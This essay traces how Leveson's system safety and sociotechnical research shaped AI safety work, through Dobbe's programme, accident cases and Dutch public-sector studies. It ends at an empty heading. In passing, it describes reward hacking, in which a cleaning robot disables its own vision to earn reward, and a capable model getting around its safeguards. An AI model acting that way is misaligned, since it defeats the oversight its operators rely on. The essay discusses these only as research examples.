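# How system safety and sociotechnical thinking entered AI safety research

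## What system safety says, and what it was arguing against

System safety is a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who run the machines and the organisations around them. Its practitioners try to design safety in from the start instead of adding safeguards to a finished product. The field grew out of American aerospace and missile programmes of the 1950s, and its best-known theorist today is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sociotechnical research, a wider tradition, studies people, organisations, rules and technology together because outcomes depend on how they interact. AI researchers began borrowing from both around 2016. Some worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Others studied the harm that automated systems were already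 doing in public services, or designed tests for generative AI.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) describes how the field began. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died. Pilots got most of the blame. In the 1950s a few aerospace engineers argued that safety had to be built into an aircraft, like performance or structural strength, but the Air Force took little notice until its new intercontinental missiles, which had no pilots to blame, kept exploding. By 1968 Jerome Lederer, who directed flight safety for NASA's Apollo programme, was saying that system safety also had to cover social factors, including designers' motivation, relations between staff and management, and the effects of the law on accident investigations.

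### Accidents as chains of failures

The approach Leveson set out to replace explains an accident as a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a mistaken operator. For example, moisture gets into a steel tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall bursts under pressure, and fragments hit someone standing nearby. An engineer prevents the accident by breaking the chain somewhere, with a protective coating, a thicker wall, lower pressure as the tank ages, or a mesh screen to catch the fragments. Fault trees are a more elaborate version of the same idea. The analyst begins with the unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Assigning a probability to each failure also lets the analyst calculate the overall risk.

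Leveson grants that this works well for tanks. Her first complaint is that somebody has to decide where the chain begins, and people often choose a convenient starting point. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, and the aircraft landed only because its pilot was exceptional. Government investigators and the subcontractor's own engineers wanted design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and settled for a fix to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on another DC-10, near Paris, and 346 people died.

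Her second complaint is about the arithmetic. Suppose a plant has four safeguards, each out of service 1% of the time (the figures are invented). If the outages are independent, all four safeguards are out together 0.01⁴ of the time, or one part in a hundred million. If instead a single cause, such as a budget cut in force 1% of the time, takes out all four, each safeguard is still available 99% of the time, but all four are out together 1% of the time, which is a million times more.

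In December 1984, a release of toxic gas from Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people. The refrigeration unit, the gas scrubber, the flare tower, the water sprays and several instruments were all out of action at once. The plant was losing money, and managers had switched off the refrigeration to cut costs, raised the temperature alarm from 11°C to 20°C to suit the warmer tanks, and halved the operating and maintenance staff. Multiplying the probabilities of the outages as if they were independent would therefore make the combination seem much less likely than it was.

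Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone aboard. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots, acted on a false sensor reading. The program did what its specification required, so making it more reliable would not have corrected the problem in the specification. A chain of events running from the sensor to the program to the crew, who could not recover, leaves out how that specification came to be accepted. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) examine this in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many of the safety activities around the new subsystem. It argued to regulators that the system's good service in a military tanker, the KC-46, was enough evidence of safety, although the airliner's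 version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots.

The MAX had a faulty sensor, so it is not a pure case of an accident in which every component worked as specified. Leveson gives a clearer example, the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during descent, they produced a brief spurious signal, as engineers expected. The software registered the signal as touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but nobody had told the programmers to ignore the leg sensors above forty metres.

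### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Engineers define reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents. People confuse the two because they often go together, but neither guarantees the other.

A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. An old railway semaphore can be unreliable and still safe, because its weighted arm drops to "stop" if the cable snaps. Frequent snapping will make many trains late, but it will not cause a collision. People can also be unreliable and safe, as when operators avert an accident by ignoring a procedure that does not suit the circumstances.

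Engineers sometimes have to choose between making failures rarer and making them less harmful. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but when it does, it ruptures at a higher pressure and does more damage.

The distinction matters most for software, which does not wear out. Leveson says that nearly all the serious software-related accidents in the two decades before her book came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. Her firmer evidence is Robyn Lutz's study of 387 software errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The dangerous errors came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Two spacecraft from one agency are limited evidence for a general rule, but the finding closely fits the Polar Lander.

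### STAMP

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which nothing kept the system's behaviour within safe limits. Broken parts are still one of several ways control can fail. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) explicitly says she is extending the old assumptions rather than discarding them.

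The theory begins with the idea that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system interact and can't be determined by examining each part separately. An engineer can test a valve's reliability on a bench, but can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing which plant it will go into. An automatic door that opens on request works well in an office building, where people may need to escape a fire, but could kill someone on a moving train.

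Analysis then starts from losses, the outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, which need not be deaths. For a planned spacecraft to study an icy moon, engineers listed as losses the contamination of the moon with organisms from Earth and a later mission mistaking those organisms for native life.

A hazard, in Leveson's sense, is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are at their worst. She puts it almost as an equation:

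hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

Leveson's definition of a hazard covers states that the system never needs to be in and that a designer has some power to prevent, such as two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation. Many other authors call any source of danger a hazard, including a mountain in an aircraft's path. For Leveson, the hazard is the aircraft flying too close to the mountain. She also rejects defining a hazard as anything that could lead to an accident, because an aircraft in the air would then be a hazard, and designers can do little about that.

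That depends on where the analyst draws the edge of the system, which Leveson acknowledges is a choice. She also says that no tool exists for identifying hazards, that identifying them takes knowledge of the field and much judgement, and that there is no correct list, only one that the stakeholders agree on. She thinks the job is usually not hard for trains and refineries. She did not need to address in her book whether the same holds for a technology whose uses nobody has settled.

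The engineer derives a safety constraint from each hazard. A safety constraint is a condition the system must meet. If the hazard is a door opening between stations, the constraint is that doors stay shut while the train moves. Constraints can conflict. For example, train doors must open only at a platform, but they must also open anywhere in an emergency. It is much cheaper to discover such a conflict on paper than after the trains are built.

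The control structure has to enforce each constraint, and Leveson draws it as a hierarchy. Legislatures are at the top, followed by regulators, company managers, project managers and operators, with the automatic controls and the physical process at the bottom. Commands, standards and budgets pass down the hierarchy, and reports, measurements and complaints come back up. There are two such hierarchies, one for developing the system and one for running it. Information has to pass between them, since an airline needs to know what the manufacturer assumed about how crews would fly the aircraft.

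At every level a controller, whether a person or a program, must meet four conditions, which Leveson takes from control theory. A thermostat is the simplest example:

- It must have a goal, here the temperature someone has set. In STAMP the goals that matter are the safety constraints.
- It must be able to act on the thing it controls, by switching the heating on and off.
- It must be able to observe the state of that thing, through a temperature sensor.
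- It must have a model of the thing, which Leveson calls a process model. The thermostat's consists of little more than the current temperature, the target and a rule about what heating does. An air traffic controller needs a far richer one, and carries it in the head.

Operators can be misinformed about a system's state in ways that a list of broken parts would not reveal. An Air Force system had a relief valve to prevent excess pressure and a second valve in case the first one stuck. An operator commanded the first valve to open. It did not move, but its indicator lights came on because they were wired to show only that power had reached the valve. The operator therefore did not open the second valve, and the system exploded. An extensive probability analysis had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together, but it had not accounted for how the lights were wired.

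When a controller's process model no longer matches the real process, the controller can give a wrong command, omit a necessary one, give one too early or too late, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. Leveson calls these unsafe control actions, and her hazard analysis procedure, STPA, works from them.

Leveson applies this to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and were warming it with ethylbenzene, as the procedure required. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. Meanwhile, liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, and a protection system closed the line to the flare, as designed, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded, although no physical safeguard had failed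 before the vessels ruptured.

The four conditions explain much of this accident. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots, and the operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. The automatic controls were set up for normal operation and helped little during a restart. Above all, designers and operators shared a process model in which ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated them. So when the reactor seemed slow to start, the operators added heat. Further up the hierarchy, managers had left inexperienced operators to write the restart instructions without review by safety engineers, and government inspectors mostly checked that the right documents existed.

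The account is persuasive, but Leveson wrote it knowing the outcome. Almost any accident will look like inadequate control once someone knows which constraint was missing, so such retellings cannot show that STAMP finds dangers other methods would overlook. Showing that requires analysts who do not know the outcome. Leveson concedes that very few scientific comparisons exist. The one she rates highest concerns a fertiliser plant where an experienced team had used HAZOP, an older method that works through possible deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a valve problem that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team then applied STPA without knowing about the fire. Leveson counts the result in STPA's favour, which is encouraging but limited evidence because it comes from one plant.

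### The theorists cited beside Leveson

AI authors usually cite Leveson alongside other theorists. The reading list for the safety engineering chapter of Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) includes her with the sociologist Charles Perrow and the essayist Nassim Taleb without distinguishing them, and Kroll and colleagues draw on both Perrow and Leveson for what they present as a single discipline of "systems safety". But these theorists disagree about whether people can prevent accidents at all, and therefore about what to do about them.

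Perrow's *Normal Accidents* appeared in 1984, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody planned (complexity) and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in (tight coupling). He thought extra safeguards add complexity and may make things worse, and that society should give up some technologies. Leveson also worries about complexity and coupling, but she thinks better design can bring them under control, though she accepts that the surest way to prevent an accidental nuclear detonation is not to build the bomb.

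Kroll and colleagues merge the two views. They call it a misconception that disasters come from inherently unforeseeable interactions, since people usually knew of the risks beforehand and did not act. Later they cite Perrow for the idea that failure is a normal behaviour of the system, which designers would probably have removed had they foreseen it. Each claim may be true of some accidents. But incentives and reporting, which are the remedy when people knew of a risk and kept quiet, will do little about an interaction that nobody imagined.

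Researchers on high-reliability organisations studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations that do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. They credited habits such as constant attention to small errors and a readiness to let the person who knows most make the decision. Leveson objects that they, too, confuse reliability with safety. Her example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sailed from Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the timetable and the cargo each made sensible decisions based on what they knew, but none of them could see the combined effect. The two positions are closer in practice than her objection suggests, because the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for submarines, which Leveson presents as a success near the end of her book, relies heavily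 on organisational habits such as audits that senior managers must also undergo and yearly reminders of past accidents.

The psychologist James Reason gave the field its most familiar picture, the Swiss cheese model, which AI policy documents later took up. Each defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason thought the chance of them lining up at any one moment was "very small indeed". Leveson's counterexample is Bhopal, where a series of decisions, many of them made to save money, weakened the defences over time. The scrubber, flare tower and water sprays there were also not designed to handle a release of that size. The criticism is slightly unfair to Reason, who also wrote that managers' decisions can lie dormant for years before they cause harm, but it does apply to anyone who uses the model to justify multiplying the failure rates of the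 slices.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who spent years on nuclear safety, is the closest of these figures to Leveson, by her own account. He argued that organisations under pressure to save money and effort migrate towards the edge of safe operation through many small decisions, each of which looks reasonable to the people making it. Eventually an ordinary variation in someone's work sets off an accident. He thought this migration was predictable and perhaps controllable, because it is a form of optimisation rather than a random walk. Leveson adopts almost all of this argument, along with his layered diagram of government, regulators, company and staff. She objects that he and his colleague Inge Svedung still drew chains of events inside each layer, and that they concentrated on running a system and took its design as given.

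Leveson's disagreement with Erik Hollnagel, a founder of resilience engineering, is wider. Hollnagel holds that work usually goes right because people make small adjustments all day, and that accidents occur when these same adjustments happen to combine badly. He therefore wants safety specialists to study ordinary successful work and strengthen people's ability to adapt. Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) discusses at length his model of accidents and his treatment of variability in human performance. She accepts that operators should sometimes depart from the rules, and her earlier book gives many examples of workers who were right to do so. But she wants designers to work out beforehand how far an operator can safely go, and to build the system to enforce that limit.

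## Where the system ends: Dobbe's programme for AI

Leveson lets the analyst decide where a system ends. An analyst who draws the boundary around a program will look for faults in the program. One who also includes the people who use it, and the rules they work under, may find that people were harmed even though the program met its specification. Roel Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer and works at Delft University of Technology, argues that AI safety researchers draw the boundary too narrowly. His programme began as a reply to a 2016 paper.

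### Accidents inside the learning agent

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to turn worries about AI accidents into problems researchers could test experimentally. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when designers give a machine-learning system the wrong objective, are careless about how it learns, or make another implementation error. The objective is the formula that scores the system's behaviour, and training adjusts the system to increase that score.

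They sorted accidents into five problems according to where the design had gone wrong, and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker, and its objective takes no account of vases.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the owner about every object.
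- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learnt in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

In every case the fault lies in the robot's objective, its training or its data. The imaginary office has no manager who cut the supervision budget and no caretaker who has learnt to ignore the robot's alarm. Amodei and colleagues deliberately kept the scope narrow, and listed privacy, fairness, security and policy as separate subjects also worth studying. They expected the danger to grow with autonomy. They wrote that people can't always correct a machine that runs an industrial process directly, whereas a system that only makes recommendations typically has limited potential for harm.

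### Early borrowings from safety engineering

Others had already begun to look at how engineers handle danger. A few months earlier, Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, compared machine learning's usual aim with a general engineering definition of safety. Training normally looks for the model with the lowest average error on a set of examples:

average error = (1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

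Here m is the number of examples, h(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and L is a penalty for the gap between them. Varshney pointed out that an average can hide rare disasters and that the examples may not resemble the cases the model is later used on. He also noted that L measures error rather than harm, so a wrong choice of video compression can get the same penalty as a wrong prison sentence. He therefore defined safety as reducing both the expected harm from events whose probabilities are known and the uncertainty about harmful events whose probabilities are unknown.

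Varshney then took four safety strategies from general engineering and looked for their equivalents in machine learning. The first is to remove a danger altogether, as engineers do by leaving hydrogen out of an airship. Insisting on a model that people can interpret might do the same. The second is to build in a margin of strength, and a machine-learning researcher can minimise the worst plausible error instead of the average one. The third is to fail safely, as a fuse does. A model can do this by declining to make a prediction and handing the case to a person. The fourth is to add safeguards outside the core design, such as audits and warnings. For machine learning, he suggested better user interfaces and open code and data.

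Varshney described machine-learning systems as components of larger sociotechnical systems, but most of his remedies changed the model. The engineering methods he borrowed were general ones based on probabilities and safety margins, and owed little to Leveson. His later paper that year, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), went slightly further and acknowledged that safety might come from sociotechnical components beyond the core algorithm.

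Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, treated the organisation that uses the AI as part of the system. Drawing on research into high-reliability organisations, he argued that the people and the machine together must have the habits of an aircraft carrier's crew, including close attention to near misses. His example was face recognition by police in South Wales, who found 234 people with outstanding warrants at 15 public events but got 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. He thought a police force could cope with that if staff checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the errors, but an officer wearing a face-recognition camera, alone with someone who may be armed, can't do those checks. He concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be made reliable.

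He also wanted AI systems to watch their human colleagues for overconfidence and complacency, and to have the power to halt operations. That would make the systems controllers of the people they work with, and he said little about who would check their judgement.

### Testing the taxonomy against real cases

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), first presented at a workshop in 2020, examines three of the five problems from the 2016 list. It compares the definition of each problem with what happened in a real case that seemed to fit.

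To illustrate the problem of safe exploration, they chose self-driving cars that companies test and improve on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the street. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reconstructed the crash from 48 official, corporate and press reports. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, the software discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but a function meant to prevent needless braking then delayed any response for one second. The alarm reached the human operator 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had looked away from the road for a third of the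 drive, and her phone was streaming a television show.

An analyst who looked only at the car would find that its perception system had failed and its operator was inattentive. Raji and Dobbe turned to the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings on the crash. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. The company had also, as Macrae notes, cut the operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and had no formal system for managing safety. Raji and Dobbe overstate the board's conclusion when they report that it named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. According to Dobbe's later account, the board gave the operator's conduct as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing factors.

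Their other road case is a crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that the system did not recognise. The driver could have braked at any moment, so the car had what AI researchers call safe interruptibility, but he didn't brake. The board blamed overreliance on the automation, which Tesla's method of checking the driver's attention had failed to prevent.

Netflix is their example of side effects. The company ran a public contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over the exposure of their private viewing records. Defining accidents as departures from the designer's intention doesn't cover this case, because Netflix harmed other people while pursuing what it wanted. The definition also doesn't cover harm done in making a model, such as harm to poorly paid workers who label disturbing images.

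Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of scalable oversight with IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept Watson from using patients' records, so it learnt from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. They add that Watson could not adapt when a breakthrough drug in 2018 changed the treatment of some lung cancers based on evidence from very few patients. The drug illustrates the weakness well, but it can't explain why the hospital gave up on Watson, because the sources they cite for that decision are from 2016 and 2017.

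The cases show that the 2016 list leaves out causes that mattered, but not how often this happens, because the authors picked a few cases for a short workshop paper. The Uber crash also supports work on technical causes, since a car that had kept track of Herzberg's movement might have braked in time, however lax Uber's managers were. Macrae's framework includes both technical and organisational causes among its five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people know and don't know) and cultural. He calls it provisional because it rests on one crash. His follow-up, *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, extended it to healthcare through interviews with developers, clinicians, managers and regulators.

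### Leveson's seven lessons for AI

Dobbe (2022) turned the criticism into a programme in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter built on seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. He defines a sociotechnical AI system as a technical artefact together with people and institutions, and for each lesson he gives a tool and a consequence for AI.

| Leveson's lesson | What it becomes for AI | Tool |
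|---|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, beyond the model | Hazard analysis that informs both the design and the control structure |
| Chains of events cannot adequately describe accidents | Set constraints on people and organisations as well as software | Accident models based on constraints and control |
| Probabilities may be a poor way to understand risk | Write down what must hold, instead of only training the model to make bad outputs rare | A process model, with the four conditions for a controller |
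| Operator error is a product of the operator's surroundings | Keep the pictures of the system held by designers, operators and affected people in line | Design that offers several ways to act, allows small steps, and gives time to notice and undo mistakes |
| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include suppliers, cloud platforms and other dependencies | STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis procedure |
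| Systems drift towards higher risk | Keep checking after launch | Audits, accident investigations and reporting systems |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build an organisation where people can report problems | "Just culture", Sidney Dekker's approach to deciding openly who judges a mistake, and how |

Dobbe also takes his rule for drawing the boundary from Leveson. The system should include the conditions behind accidents that its designers have some control over. His example is software that predicts where crime will happen. Even if researchers adjust the model until its outputs pass a mathematical test of fairness, police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, and who have discretion in how they use the predictions, will go on making more arrests there. Those arrests become data for the next version. Correcting the model alone can't stop this loop, but designers will at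 least see it if they include where the data comes from and how officers use the tool.

Under this rule, the system's boundary depends on who is drawing it. A software vendor has little control over patrols, so its boundary could be narrow, while the city that employs the police should draw a much wider one. Dobbe deals with this through the control structure, which has to assign responsibility for whatever the designers cannot control. This is sensible, but it requires somebody with enough authority to assign that responsibility.

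### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the chapter's most serious case, the AI only made recommendations. Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Some couples divorced, and there were suicides. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that officials had used a risk classification system, and Dobbe writes that algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. The case is evidence against expecting systems that only advise to do limited harm.

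Dobbe applies the four conditions a controller must meet. Here the controller is the classification system together with the officials who relied on it, and the families are part of the process it controls.

Dobbe finds no safeguards for the first condition, the goal. A suitable safety constraint would have ruled out condemning a family without justification and required a proper way for the family to contest the verdict.

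Observation failed too, because the system worked from inputs that Dobbe calls illegitimate. A family's ethnicity, for example, does not show whether it has committed fraud. Earlier in 2020, a court in The Hague had struck down SyRI, another Dutch fraud-detection system, partly because the law behind it did not disclose which facts could justify classing someone as higher risk.

The system's process model left out how a false accusation affects a household's finances and health. Dobbe thinks this omission was central, because designers who had modelled the consequences of error would have seen which constraints they needed.

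Dobbe lists the remaining condition, the ability to act, with the other failures, noting that the system informed decisions. Strictly speaking, though, the authorities met this condition, because they had ample power over the families. The problem was that they used this power without meeting the other three conditions.

Dobbe's analysis identifies design choices that could have been different, which a verdict of "biased algorithm" would not. It is also another account written after the outcome was known, and while official inquiries were still under way. Dobbe gives AI a central role in the harm, but also describes it as part of a wider policy that dehumanised families. The four conditions can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the policy, or show how many families the same policy would have ruined with paper files. This may not matter to someone who wants to prevent the next scandal,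 but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to measure the danger of AI, because a system boundary wide enough to include the policy makes AI safety hard to distinguish from good public administration.

### What Dobbe added to Leveson

Leveson already held that stakeholders must agree on which losses count. Dobbe also asked who gets to be a stakeholder. He wants the vulnerable people whom a system affects to have a say in how it is designed and controlled, much as healthcare came to centre on patient safety. This follows from the benefits case, where the people who knew most about the harm had the least influence over the system.

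Dobbe also gives power more prominence than most engineers would. He extends the analysis to the large technology companies that own the cloud platforms on which public bodies build their systems, since a city can't enforce a safety requirement on software that it neither controls nor understands. He is just as suspicious of his own tools, because whoever maps the system decides whose actions count as control and whose complaints count as feedback. System safety methods, he warns, "will always redraw, solidify and impose power relationships". He doesn't think this is always bad, but he wants analysts to be open about it.

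*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier paper that Dobbe co-wrote, borrowed the term "sociotechnical gap" for the distance between what society needs from a system and what technology can support. It criticised proposals that treat safety as a criterion of technical design, operating conditions or user experience. If the gap is too wide in a particular setting, one answer is not to use AI there. Dobbe hopes that evidence from system safety will help people decide when using AI is a good idea. Dietterich had said something similar about unreliable organisations, and Leveson about nuclear weapons, but Dobbe treats a decision not to use AI as an ordinary outcome of the analysis.

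### Can research on models show that AI is safe?

In January 2025, 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI and the technical means of reducing them. Within days came Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a policy brief timed for a summit in Paris. It contains no new data. It applies the programme to general-purpose models, and the reasoning comes to roughly this:

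1. Safety belongs to a whole system, including its people and institutions.
2. Harm from AI arises when a model interacts with the rest of that system.
3. AI safety research mostly studies the model and the software attached to it.
4. Therefore this research cannot, by itself, establish that an AI system is safe.

In Leveson's field, safety is almost by definition a property of whole systems. Dobbe supports this with examples showing that a system can be safe with an inaccurate component and dangerous with an accurate one. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flights stay safe because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Facial recognition has become more accurate, which makes it more dangerous when used by someone who wants to persecute a minority.

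The principle applies more to showing that a component is safe than to showing that it is unsafe, though. A bench test can show that a valve will burst, even if it can't show that the valve is safe in every plant. Similarly, research on a model alone might show that it is unfit for almost any use. Dobbe seems to accept this, since he allows that evidence about a model's outputs may be a reason to reconsider using it.

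The premise that harm arises from interaction between a model and its surroundings is true of almost any harm in a weak sense, because a model can't hurt anyone unless someone runs it. The stronger reading is that the surroundings usually contribute more to the harm than the model does. The evidence for this is a small set of cases, mostly about cars and public services, chosen by people who already favoured the conclusion.

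As a description of AI safety research, the third premise fits the cleaning robot well but the 2025 report less so. The report defined a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. This is wider than a model but still leaves out the user. Dobbe objects that such a boundary hides some of the remedies, including training requirements, working procedures and outright bans. The report also defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, which he reads as a definition of reliability. He credits the report for recommending system safety approaches but notes that its executive summary omits the recommendation.

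The conclusion follows if it includes the words "by itself". Dobbe makes a stronger claim in the heading of his closing argument, that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and this claim runs into a practical difficulty.

Leveson's method starts from the losses in a particular setting. The same language model may draft a school essay or summarise a patient's notes, so its developer has no single setting to analyse. Dobbe thinks this confirms his view. He cites what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limits, so people keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should do, or even what it should not do. Dobbe considers general-purpose models the extreme case. For safety-critical work, he often favours a simpler system built for the job. Where an organisation does use a general model, it should set safety requirements for its own setting and derive from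 them what the model must do.

This is good advice for a hospital or a benefits office, which can choose its tools and analyse its own procedures. It is less useful to a developer about to release a model to the public, or to someone at home who asks that model for medical advice with no organisation in between. One could reply that the developer is an organisation too. It decides whether to release the model, monitors its use, and can withdraw it. An analyst could examine these activities as a control structure, but only for the uses somebody had thought of.

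Another objection is that a capable model may itself be the source of danger. Amodei and colleagues had already pointed to autonomous systems whose harm people may be unable to correct. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that safety engineering for software assumes a control structure that people have explicitly programmed, whereas a machine-learning system learns its own and stores it in weights that nobody can read. Leveson uses "control structure" more broadly, for a hierarchy that includes human controllers, whom nobody programmed either. Dobbe can therefore reply that engineers should expect the model to fail and put their effort into the safeguards around it.

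That reply works as long as the safeguards can contain the model. If a model could get around them, people would need to know what it is inclined to do, which requires research on the model. Such research is compatible with Dobbe's programme, because a wide system boundary still includes the model. But he offers little guidance on it, and his cases involve systems that were badly made or badly used, none of which worked against the people in charge.

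### Trying the programme in Dutch public bodies

Most of the empirical work has focused on government. In *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve Dutch professionals who design, manage or supervise machine-learning systems for public decisions. They compared the risks the interviewees saw with those Leveson's theory would predict, and found that the interviewees did not set explicit safety goals and constraints, bring systemic factors into design, develop control structures, or consider that systems tend to drift towards higher risk.

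TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer* recommends that officials identify in advance which accidents they want to prevent, and continue to address safety after launch.

The four gaps are useful to know about, but the study doesn't justify the conclusion by Delfos and colleagues that their observations support looking at machine learning through systems theory. The researchers counted it as a fit when interviewees mentioned something the theory covers and as a gap in the interviewees' thinking when they didn't, so it is hard to imagine an interview that would have counted as evidence against the theory. They also did not examine whether officials who adopt these ideas do less harm.

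Later studies turned from officials' views to particular systems. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, examined a model that a large Dutch city had once used to help detect welfare fraud. They identified five types of hazard the model could have created and considered whether a technique for explaining its outputs would have helped with each. This is a good use of the wide boundary, because it tests whether a technical remedy would address a specific hazard. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, combined system safety analysis with a study of the actors involved, because the causes of harm in welfare often span several organisations.

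The fullest attempt to bring outsiders into the analysis is *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers started from a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms the city uses. Dobbe, a co-author, had been involved in creating the Dutch algorithm register, according to TU Delft's profile *A safe and just algorithm start with a systems perspective*. From the city's list the researchers chose Avola, which helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people have written to match the law and does not use machine learning.

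Eight people took part: four from the city, two from the municipal ombudsman, who handles citizens' complaints, and two from civil society groups. In three-hour workshops, six of them added whatever they thought was missing from a large printed map of the system, which was drawn mostly from the register. City staff filled in the political bodies above them. The civil society staff added routes for complaints, including the courts and the data protection authority, and asked who had carried out the risk assessments and when. De Troya and colleagues merged the six maps and did the rest of the hazard analysis themselves.

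They then worked out how harm could pass through the whole structure. Suppose a citizen's record is out of date, so Avola wrongly finds her ineligible. A caseworker who believes that the software simply applies the law approves the result. She complains, but staff handle complaints one at a time and nobody looks for a pattern, so the developer never hears of the fault. The ombudsman asks how the rules were tested and finds no detail in the documents. This scenario is hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But the city's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights makes it easier to believe. Its answer to a question about error rates was that errors happen but are too marginal to quantify. The public register recorded only that the assessment existed.

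The study also tested Dobbe's hope that wider participation would improve the analysis, with mixed results. The ombudsman's staff contributed least to the map. One of them said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it, and the other called the systems view a completely different way of thinking from theirs. No benefits applicants, caseworkers or Avola developers took part. De Troya and colleagues defend the use of intermediaries, arguing that affected people often need expert help to make their case. This is reasonable, but it still leaves out the people Dobbe most wanted to include.

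The researchers say that the register alone would not have revealed the hazards they found. This is a weak test of their method, because the register disclosed so little and they had also read the city's internal assessment. An experienced auditor with the same documents might have found the same gaps.

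## Finding hazards: STPA applied to machine learning

Dobbe's programme depends on finding the hazards in a system made up of people and rules as well as software. Leveson's procedure for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes in four steps. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each could come about. Most of the handbook's examples come from aircraft and power plants, but researchers have since tried the same steps on machine learning.

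### The four steps on one example

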